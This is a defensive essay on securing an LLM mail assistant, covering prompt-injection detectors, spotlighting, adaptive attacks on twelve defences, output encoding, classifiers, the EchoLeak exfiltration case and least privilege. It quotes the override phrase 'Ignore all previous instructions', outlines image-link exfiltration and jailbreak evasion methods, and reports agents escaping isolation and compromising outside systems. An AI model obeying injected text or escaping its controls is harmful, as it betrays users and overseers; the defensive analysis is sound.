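Software security has an older case of code and data sharing one space. A C program may set aside room for 20 characters and then copy in 30 without checking the length. The last ten overwrite whatever lies next in memory, and if that includes the address of the next piece of code to run, whoever supplied the characters can take over the program. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, attribute about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities to such memory errors. That figure fits large C and C++ products better than software in general, where web flaws such as SQL injection also make up a large share.

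Decades of protective measures made these attacks harder, but the researchers say attackers got past every one. Writing the program in a language such as Rust, Go or Python does prevent the overwriting, as does proving mathematically that the code is free of such errors. The researchers conclude that defenders can't win where code and data have no clear boundary, and should change the environment instead of patching each attack. They predicted that attackers would keep winning against LLMs until someone found a more principled defence.

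The comparison with memory errors supports David C's warning about patches, but it has two weaknesses. First, memory-safe languages already existed and could do most of what C could, while no LLM on the market yet separates instructions from data and performs as well as the current ones. Second, a memory error has an exact definition, so a compiler or a running program can check whether a write goes past the end of its allotted space. Nobody can define as exactly when an email has had too much influence on a reply.

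The prediction now looks too pessimistic in one respect. Training has since made injection attacks much less successful, without any change to the models' basic design. Some attacks still succeed, and developers have several methods for making this rarer.

### Deny-lists and detectors

The simplest form of input validation is a deny-list, which blocks any email that contains a known attack phrase. Williams-King and colleagues report that "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode system prompts on OpenAI's models for 22 months, until July 2024. A deny-list would have caught that phrase but not a paraphrase or a Portuguese translation. David C advises against the method because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways. A deny-list would also block a security newsletter that quoted the phrase as a warning.

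A detection classifier replaces the list with a small model. Developers train it on harmless texts and known attacks to score how closely a new text resembles an attack. The application withholds texts that score above a chosen threshold. This catches many reworded attacks, but a lower threshold also blocks more ordinary mail.

Because attacks are rare, even a low error rate can mean that most flagged messages are harmless. Suppose the company receives 10,000 outside emails a day, two of which contain injections, and the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless messages. It will withhold about 100 harmless emails a day to stop two attacks, so about 98 per cent of flagged messages will be false alarms. Reviewers who see that every day are likely to start approving messages without reading them.

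Detectors can also prevent an agent from finishing the user's task. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a widely used detector, with the small model Qwen3-4B. PromptGuard blocked most injections, but it discarded every document it flagged, so the agent also lost information it needed. Under one attack, the agent finished the user's task only 16 per cent of the time.

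### Marking untrusted content

The application can mark an email instead of blocking it. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft call this spotlighting and describe three versions. In the first, the application puts a symbol before and after the email and uses the system prompt to tell the model not to follow any instructions between the symbols. In the second, called datamarking, it also replaces every space with a symbol, so the mark runs through the whole text. In the third, the application encodes the email, for example in base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode as it processes the input.

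They tested the methods on 1,000 artificial documents, each with an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction in about half of the documents it summarised. Putting symbols at the beginning and end of each document cut the rate by roughly half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not harm the model's performance on four standard language tests, but encoding did, because GPT-3.5 made mistakes in decoding. The larger GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

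An attacker who learns which marker the application uses can write it into the email. Hines and colleagues therefore suggest using a new random marker for each request. If the marker has five characters from a set of 30, an attacker has one chance in 30⁵, or about 24 million, of guessing it. This calculation is sound, but the model might still follow a persuasive sentence that carries the correct marker.

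It isn't clear why marking works. Hines and colleagues suppose that it makes the source of each passage more obvious to the model, but say they don't clearly understand the effect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's experiments with an application that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. The researchers found that this worked mainly by breaking attack phrases into unfamiliar tokens, which the model was less likely to act on. They expected it to work poorly in some languages. If they are right, marking works more by disrupting the wording of an attack than by helping the model recognize whose instructions to follow, and an attacker can look for phrases that still work with the markers inserted.

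The original tests also used models from 2023 or earlier, and they were easy, since a demand for a single keyword is much cruder than a plausible request to forward a price list.

### Training models to rank instructions

Model makers can also train the model to follow an order of authority, in which the system prompt outranks the user and both outrank text from emails or web pages. They train it on conversations where these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. A request for the price list inside an email should then have no more effect than any other sentence in that email. Williams-King and colleagues date OpenAI's first public attempt at this to 2024 and note that attackers could still exploit the confusion between sources.

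A model can be trained on successful attacks to resist them, but the result depends on which attacks are used, and a large collection may repeat the same few tricks. Help Net Security reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in which two automated tools attacked Qwen3-4B. One tool succeeded on 69 per cent of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. The other succeeded on 33 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks they hadn't seen.

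The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. At its weakest it failed in 19 of 40 tasks, while the other copy failed in 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked tasks in which simple attacks already worked. But the tool with more successful attacks also gave the weaker defence in three of their four set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks compared wording, so changing capital letters was enough to pass them.

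The same team then rewarded its attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request before taking it. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. When attackers could revise their text about 250 times, they still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks.

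OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training a model against an automated attacker that improves alongside it through self-play, so the model doesn't practise on a fixed list of attacks. Earlier experience with image-recognition systems supports this approach, since those systems gained lasting protection when they were trained against attacks generated during training. Even then, they were protected only against the kinds of attack included in that training.

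### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

Most developers of these defences had tested them on fixed collections of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, which is closer to what a serious attacker would do. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A program proposed attack texts, measured how well they worked and revised the most promising ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

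Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but rose above 90 per cent for most of them under adaptive attack.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or marks | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 96–98% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
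| | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With this method or spotlighting, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the reported rate was 2 per cent. Other defences use hidden checks, which rely on something the attacker is supposed not to know. MELON, for instance, runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the model makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the untrusted text.

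The detectors failed partly because many successful attacks read like ordinary office notices, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also have flagged real notices. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless or opportunistic attackers.

Each percentage comes from an attacker with plenty of computing power who revises the text until it works, so it doesn't predict how often a single email would get through. The tests also differ so much that the researchers warn against ranking the defences by them. The automated attacks on detectors had access to the detector's score for each attempt. A stranger who emails the company would not see those scores, but could often buy the same product and practise on it. The people in the competition also had only limited feedback, and as a group they succeeded in every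 scenario on which the researchers compared them with the automated search, which succeeded in 69 per cent.

The study matters to a standard mostly as a warning about evidence. A low attack success rate on a fixed list shows only that the defence stops most of the attacks on that list. A company that records such a result as proof of input validation claims much more than it tested.

### Injection rates in 2026

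The models in the adaptive study are now old, and their successors resist injection much better. Many of the newer figures come from attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one competition in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing, and every model failed at least some of the time.

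*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5 per cent for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

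OpenAI has since improved too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts for Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures for Sol differ by seven percentage points, probably because they used different attacks or settings, so Astra's 8.5 per cent isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent.

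OpenAI's internal test shows a much bigger improvement than Gray Swan's. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for the earlier model, so failures fell about eighteenfold, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests count failures differently, and the internal one also uses attacks from GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses to train its models. A model will do best against the kind of attack it was trained on, so Gray Swan's test is the better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

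Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provided more independent figures in late 2026. It keeps its test items private so they can't end up in training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which companies can download and run themselves, failed 94.3 per cent of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a failure rate of 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. For the mail assistant, the choice of model could therefore matter more than any filter the company puts in front of it.

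The result also depends on how the model interacts with its surroundings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without additional safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios but still had some in Gray Swan's broader benchmark. A company has to ask for figures from a setting like its own, and even zero failures in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out later ones.

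### What a 99 per cent filter lets through

Small failure rates add up when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that it stops two in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore:

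1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

Against a filter that stops 99 per cent of injection attempts, an attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded by the 69th attempt. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent lowers the chance of a success within 100 attempts from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, but the chance is 63 per cent again after 1,000 attempts, and sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing. A parameterised query, by contrast, stops every attempt to turn its value into a command, so repetition does not help the attacker.

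Real attempts aren't independent, however, so the table below compares the formula with published rates. The fourth column gives the rate the formula predicts from the success rate for one attempt, and the last gives the rate the testers measured.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
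| Claude Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the 63 per cent matches the filter example only by coincidence. In all four rows, the formula predicts more successes than the testers found, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, if an attack always worked on one task in 100 and never on the other 99, the average success rate would be 1 per cent after one attempt and still 1 per cent after 100. Attempts that only reword the same trick have a similar effect because they tend to fail together.

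The formula gives every attempt the same chance of success, which can also make a defence look safer than it is. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance with the next email, so a filter that stopped 99 per cent of the first emails might stop far fewer of the later ones. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks depend on this learning.

The formula also does not account for attackers reusing an attack. Once an email gets past the 99 per cent filter, the attacker can send it to every company with the same model and filter, and a thousand such companies can all lose their price lists to it. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks in Gray Swan's earlier tests also worked on other models.

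## Checking outputs that have no fixed format

Some injections will get past any filter, so the company also has to check what the model writes. How well it can do this depends on what receives the text. Browsers, databases and command lines read text by fixed rules, which a developer can use to make a reply harmless, but no such rules exist for a summary that an employee reads.

### When a program reads the reply

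OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* applies an old rule to replies that go to another program: the application should treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends. Anyone who can influence the model's input can influence its output, so an application that passes replies straight to a database gives those people indirect access to it.

Suppose the mail assistant shows its summaries on an internal web page. A stranger's email tells the model to end the summary with a script, and the model complies. The server pastes the summary into the page, and the employee's browser receives this:

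```
<p>A supplier asks about delivery dates. <script>copyInbox()</script></p>
```

Here `copyInbox()` stands for the attacker's code. The browser treats anything between the script tags as a program and runs it while the employee is logged in. Output encoding prevents this by replacing the characters that have a special meaning in a web page. With `<` written as `&lt;` and `>` as `&gt;`, the browser receives:

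```
<p>A supplier asks about delivery dates. &lt;script&gt;copyInbox()&lt;/script&gt;</p>
```

The server encodes every summary the same way, so the browser displays any tags as ordinary characters and doesn't run them. The server therefore doesn't need to detect the attack.

The right encoding depends on where the text goes. A link whose address begins with `javascript:` can run code without any angle brackets, so the application also has to check the start of each address. Encoding everything also removes bold type and tables, which need tags. Developers who want to keep them use a sanitiser, which lets through a short list of harmless tags and deletes the rest.

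Discourse, an open-source forum program, omitted this step in a feature that uses an LLM to sort posts for moderators. MITRE's *Discourse has Stored XSS in AI Triage Automation* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-27740, explains that the review page marked the model's raw output as safe and displayed it. An attacker could write a post that made the model return a script, which ran when a moderator opened the flagged post. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.1, and Discourse fixed it without having to make the model resist injection. On the same day, OSV's *CVE-2026-27570* (2026) recorded a similar flaw, in which Discourse put the titles of shared AI conversations into a page without sanitising them.

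A reply can also leak data without running a script. An injected instruction might get the model to add an image whose address contains a figure from the price list. When the browser loads the image, it sends the figure to the attacker's server. A content security policy, which limits where the browser may load material from, can block the request. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of OWASP's latest list, the entry on output handling now covers such images, as well as terminals that act on control codes in a reply. The entry still fell from fifth place to tenth, which Invicti attributes to the other risks becoming more urgent.

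### When the reply is supposed to be a command

Encoding works because a summary should never run as code, but some applications ask the model to write code. Vanna turns plain-language questions into SQL. NIST's *CVE-2024-7764 Detail* (2025) describes a flaw in version 0.6.2 that let an attacker inject SQL by putting a semicolon and an SQL command into a question. The function that extracted SQL from the model's reply discarded the model's query and kept the attacker's, which ran if it passed a validity check. OpenCVE's *SQL Injection in vanna-ai/vanna* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.1.

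OWASP recommends parameterised queries for database operations that involve model output. These protect the database when the model supplies only the values, but not when it writes the whole command. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat feature to delete every table, and the model does so by writing a query that could be valid SQL.

A safer design limits the model to a schema, a description of the fields a reply must have and the values each may take. The developer writes the permitted queries in advance, and the model chooses one and fills in the details:

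```
{"query": "orders_by_customer", "customer_id": 4182}
```

Ordinary code rejects the reply if the query isn't on the list or the customer number isn't a whole number. Otherwise, it runs the chosen query with the number as a parameter. Some systems enforce the schema as the model writes, by excluding any token that would break it. Either way, users can no longer ask questions that the developer didn't foresee.

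PlotAI, which uses an LLM to write Python code, couldn't adopt such a schema without losing most of its flexibility. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-1497 Detail*, PlotAI didn't validate the code, so an attacker could use it to run any Python program. The Polish response team CERT.PL rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The vendor disabled the vulnerable line and said it wouldn't release a patch, so anyone who wants the feature has to restore the line and accept the risk. Encoding the output can't help, because the code has to run for the product to work. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, the entry for unvalidated output from generative AI, recommends running such a component without privileges, which limits what bad code can do.

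These flaws are a reason to start from existing standards. MITRE notes that many flaws reported as prompt injection resemble ordinary injection, except that the hostile text arrives through the model's output. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores an attacker's text and later puts it into a command. A tester who knows that pattern can look for it in an LLM application if the test plan treats the model's output as untrusted.

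### When a person reads the reply

NIST's catalogue includes a control for output as well, SI-15, under which an organisation checks that a program's output is consistent with the expected content. For a payroll program, somebody can write down what to expect. For the mail assistant, a schema can cover part of the answer to the supplier:

```
{"order": 4182, "delivery_date": "2026-11-14"}
```

The reply passes the schema check because the order number is a whole number and the date is a real date. If the delivery schedule lists 28 November instead, the reply is false, but the check can't detect this because a schema describes only the form of an answer and contains no information about deliveries.

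The application could catch the mistake by comparing the date with the schedule. But if code can look up the right date, it can also put that date into the email without using the model. The comparison gets much harder when the assistant writes, "You should have everything by the middle of the month, unless the port is still closed." A second model could compare that sentence with the schedule, but it would make mistakes too.

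OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* recommends ways to reduce false answers, such as retrieving verified documents, validating key outputs automatically and having trained people check important replies. A tester can confirm that a company does these things, but this doesn't show that any particular reply is true.

### Looking for secrets in free text

Many companies already use data-leak prevention, software that searches outgoing messages for confidential information. It works well for payment cards because their numbers follow a pattern. Most have 16 digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. Only one random 16-digit number in ten has the correct check digit, so testing it removes most false alarms.

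Unlike a card number, a discount has no fixed format or check digit for a filter to test. Suppose the price list gives a customer called Harlow 18 per cent off. A rule that searches for "Harlow" near "18%" would catch a copied line, but not "Harlow pays 82 pence in the pound". Software that looks for passages copied from confidential files would miss it too. An attacker can even get a card number past a filter that matches digit patterns by asking the model to spell out the digits as words. Conventional leak prevention has always had this weakness, since employees can paraphrase too, but an LLM can reword an entire price list in seconds.

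MITRE suggests "semantic comparators", which look for similar meaning instead of identical wording. One way to build them is to turn each secret and each outgoing reply into embeddings and flag the pairs that are close together. This could catch the sentence about 82 pence. It might also flag "Harlow has asked about its discount again", which reveals no secret. MITRE gives no error rates for the method.

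Even a perfect comparison of meaning wouldn't show whether a reply is a leak. The sentence about Harlow is fine in an email to Harlow's account manager but damaging in one to a competitor. The check therefore also needs the recipient's identity and permissions, which makes it partly access control.

### Output classifiers

To detect harmful content, developers use an output classifier, usually a smaller language model that labels a reply safe or unsafe. They train it on examples labelled by people or other models. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes the training data of several classifiers. WildGuard's training data contains 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs, labelled with 13 categories of risk. BeaverDam uses 14. WildGuard also judges whether a model has refused a request.

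As with injection detectors, the choice of threshold trades misses against false alarms. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared several classifiers on the same texts:

| Classifier | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose LLMs, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |

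The classifier ShieldGemma raises few false alarms but misses half of the harmful texts. WildGuard catches far more of them, with more false alarms. WildGuard also made fewer errors of both kinds than Aegis, so classifiers differ in more than the threshold they use for flagging a text. Test scores may overstate how accurate some classifiers are if their training data included texts from the test.

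Anthropic has published much lower refusal rates for its own system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the input and output classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false alarms, such as an increase of half a percentage point on one collection of longer conversations.

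Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a lightweight first check on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This added 3.5 per cent to the computation required, compared with 150 per cent for a single classifier that examines every exchange. The system refused 0.05 per cent of real requests. Testers didn't find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. None of their methods got the model to answer all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

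These rates are consistent with the table because most of Anthropic's users ask about things far from the dangerous subjects the system guards against, while a benchmark can include many borderline texts. A chemistry teacher might be refused far more often than the average suggests, so a company choosing a classifier should measure false alarms on its own traffic.

A prompt's language and encoding also affect how well classifiers work. *Bielik Guard* (2026) found that multilingual classifiers wrongly flagged 16 to 17 per cent of Polish users' prompts. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 classifiers on prompts, reasoning and final responses, and found that even leading ones did badly when attackers had disguised their prompts with a cipher or base64.

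A detection rate is almost useless to a buyer without a false-alarm rate. *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) tested five versions of Llama Guard on 100 hostile prompts, and the versions caught between 7 and 76 of them. The set contained no harmless prompts, so a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored 100. *Omni-UBench* (2026) warns about this problem and scores classifiers on usefulness and reliability as well as safety.

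For the mail assistant, the categories a classifier detects matter more than its error rates. A classifier trained to recognise harmful content, such as violence or hate, isn't trained to flag an email that contains the price list or the wrong delivery date. Whether a security standard should require such a classifier depends on how the standard defines security.

### Whether harmful content is a security matter

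On the narrow view, security means confidentiality, integrity and availability, and what a model may say is a question for safety policy. The weakness registers were built for this view, and Singh and colleagues found that CWE has no equivalent for misinformation. MITRE's description of CWE-1426 is broader and covers output that violates a "security, content, or privacy policy". But MITRE advises analysts against using this entry for real vulnerabilities and recommends older entries, such as code injection, instead.

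OWASP takes the broader view. Its first list included "Overreliance", meaning that people and systems trust false output without checking it. In the 2025 edition, OWASP replaced this with misinformation, which it called a core vulnerability. One of its examples is Air Canada, which a traveller successfully sued after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information. In another, a medical chatbot harms patients with bad advice, and OWASP states explicitly that this requires no attacker.

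These cases can count as security problems even without an attacker. ISO's example of lost integrity is an employee who deletes a row by mistake. If the mail assistant writes a wrong delivery date into the order database, the company's records become inaccurate. That is a loss of integrity under any definition, so even the narrow view covers some false output. If the assistant gives the same date in a chat instead, the records stay correct and only the customer is misinformed.

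Attackers can also exploit false output. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. OWASP describes attackers who find the names that assistants invent most often and publish malicious packages under them. A developer who follows the assistant's advice then installs the attacker's code, which is an ordinary supply-chain compromise.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's 2026 edition expands misinformation to include false output credible enough to influence a workflow or an agent's action. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. According to Invicti, practitioners had voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, while the incidents put it near the top. It rose only from ninth place to seventh because the vote counts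 for three-quarters of the ranking. The incidents are good evidence that false output often causes trouble, but they can't show that it belongs in a security standard, because OWASP had already decided to count it.

A standard that takes the narrow view can consist mostly of requirements a tester can check, such as encoding every reply before a browser displays it. But nobody may take charge of what the standard leaves out. Air Canada's chatbot could have passed every such test and still misled travellers. To prevent this, the standard would have to require the company to name someone responsible for content and to say which policy applies.

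The broad view closes that gap but makes the standard harder to test. The company must first define harmful content, and a pharmacy's definition will differ from a toy shop's. The requirements then become statistical limits on the share of harmful replies the classifier misses and the share of harmless ones it blocks, measured on a named set of tests. Security testers can measure those rates, but they can't judge whether the medical advice in the test set is sound.

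An employee might jailbreak the assistant into writing malicious software by presenting the request as a scene from a novel. The company has lost no data, its records are intact and the assistant still works. On the narrow view, the application has no vulnerability, and the matter belongs to the model maker's safety policy. On the broad view, the company should treat the jailbreak as a security failure, even if nobody ever runs the software, because the employee has bypassed a safeguard.

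Researchers tend to use terms that fit the broad view. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measures a "vulnerability discovery rate" for jailbreaks, Shahin and Alsmadi classify them under prompt injection, and Singh and colleagues list them among threats that can expose sensitive data. Singh and colleagues' classification fits either view, because a jailbreak that gets the assistant to reveal a colleague's personnel file causes a loss of confidentiality.

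A standard for applications could reasonably cover only jailbreaks that expose data, change records or trigger actions the user isn't allowed to take, and leave forbidden text to a separate content policy. The standard would then not cover malicious software written by a jailbroken model, although that software could harm other companies. The application's developer can add a classifier or switch models but can't retrain a rented model, so a rule against such output is better addressed mainly to the model's maker.

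## Access control when the model can act

A tool call can be correctly formed, contain nothing offensive and still send an email the company never wanted to send. Access control decides who may do what, usually by checking identities and permissions. Those checks work on the mail assistant's tool calls as they do on any program's, but they don't establish whose instructions the assistant is following.

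### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a component induced to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. MITRE's entry for this weakness, *CWE-441*, gives an example from a computer chip. Low-trust code tries to read secrets in a protected part of the chip, and the access control blocks it. The code then instructs a data-copying component to copy the secrets to a place the code can read. That component makes the request under its own identity, which has permission, so the copy succeeds. To fix this, the component has to pass on the identity of the code that started the request, so that the access control can refuse the request.

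The mail assistant is a deputy of this kind because it can open the price list and a stranger can't. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of new mail, and the model follows the instruction in white text to send the price list to an outside address.

| Step | Permission check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The employee opens the assistant | Is the employee logged in? | Yes |
| The assistant reads the new mail | May it read this inbox? | Yes |
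| It searches for the price list | May this employee open the price list? | Yes |
| It calls the mail tool | May the assistant send mail for this employee? | Yes |
| The mail server receives the message | Is the assistant's token valid? | Yes |

Every answer in the table is correct, but the price list still leaves the company. The system prompt forbids sending internal documents outside, but that is only an instruction to the model, and no other part of the application enforces it.

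The fix for the chip doesn't help here because the assistant already passes on the employee's identity, and the request did begin with the employee. On the chip, a single component issues each instruction, so the hardware can label it with its source, but the assistant generates a tool call from one sequence of text that mixes several sources, and ordinary code can't work out whose words led to the call. David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". To estimate the possible harm, he suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools.

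MITRE notes that the term "confused deputy" could describe most attacks, since a program with an SQL injection flaw also has access that the attacker lacks. Singh and colleagues classify prompt injection as both instruction injection and a confused-deputy attack. The second classification is more useful to a developer, who can't change how a rented model reads text but can change what the application lets it do.

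### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs reported a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack. Copilot could read an employee's mail and every file the employee could open. An outsider sent the employee an email that looked like normal business but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put them all into the model's input.

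The instructions made Copilot leak confidential details through the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, so the employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft had a detector for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of sites from which the software could load images. The attack got past all three. It got past the list by going through a Microsoft service that was on it.

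Microsoft finished repairing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, so customers didn't have to install anything. It published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes some links and images from incoming outside mail and that customers can reportedly keep it from using outside mail in certain contexts. Removing links and images closes one route of attack. Excluding outside mail addresses the cause, which is the mixing of outside text with internal documents, but it also means that Copilot's answers ignore what outsiders have written.

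Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from a production system, although Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. The method was not new. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about LLM security, had already seen similar leaks in about a dozen products, though those required the user to click. He calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

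Copilot could not send email on its own, but data leaked through the software that displayed its answers. Someone who reviewed only Copilot's tools would have concluded that it had no way to send data out. A review of an assistant's privileges has to include such routes.

Reddy and Gujral also match the steps of the attack to controls in NIST's SP 800-53. They place the use of an outsider's email in an internal query under AC-6 (least privilege), and the outgoing link and image under AC-4 (information flow). The catalogue had a relevant control for each step before Copilot existed. But Microsoft's filters would also have counted as measures under some of these controls. The controls state a goal and leave the method to the organisation, and the usual methods don't achieve the goal when a model reads the text.

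### Least privilege for a single request

An administrator can apply least privilege to a conventional program once, because the program's tasks don't change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, uses Android apps as an example. The developer of an app knows what it will do and picks its permissions from a fixed list. An LLM assistant has no fixed purpose, so over a year it may need every permission the company can give it, though it needs very few for any one request.

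The company can therefore set permissions for each request. If the employee asks only for a summary, the application can leave the inbox readable and disconnect the document search and the mail tool. The model may still write a tool call that sends the price list, but ordinary code blocks it. If the employee wants an answer sent to the supplier, the application can allow a search of the delivery schedules and one message to the supplier's usual address. A hidden line in a newsletter then can't make the assistant send anything to a third party. If the attacker controls the supplier's mailbox, the assistant might still send too much of the schedules, but not the price list.

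Either the developer or a model has to turn the employee's request into permissions. The developer can provide separate "Summarise" and "Reply" buttons, each with its own permissions. These buttons are easy to test but don't cover unusual requests. A model can instead choose the permissions from the employee's request before the application loads any outside text, so that a stranger can't influence the choice. However, the model may misunderstand the request, and a vague one such as "Deal with whatever came in this morning" could justify almost any permission. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes checking that a policy matches what the user meant as an open research problem.

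In general, the paper recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A small piece of ordinary code, called a reference monitor, allows or refuses every action, regardless of whether an attacker, a mistake or the model's own objectives led to it. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents had reached outside systems without authorisation during tests, so the threat model has to include the LLM itself as well as outsiders. In the case the paper cites, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

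The researchers also examined eleven attacks on real products and judged that roughly half involved excessive privileges, but that all of them involved information flowing somewhere it shouldn't. A permission determines whether the assistant may open the price list, but it doesn't restrict where the contents may go afterwards.

### Lowering privileges after reading

David C recommends reducing an LLM's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The mail assistant starts with the employee's privileges. Once it reads a newsletter, the application treats the assistant as though the newsletter's author were operating it. That author can't search the company's documents or send mail in the employee's name, so the assistant can't either. It can still show the employee a summary. The application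 applies the rule to every newsletter, so it doesn't have to detect an attack.

The principle is much older than LLMs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) identifies it as a "low watermark" policy and traces it to a 1977 report by Biba on protecting data integrity. The paper's system, ELBA, labels each piece of data with who may see it and which sources have influenced it. When the agent reads something, ELBA adds the new source to the agent's own label. Ordinary code then compares that label with the requirements of each action before allowing it.

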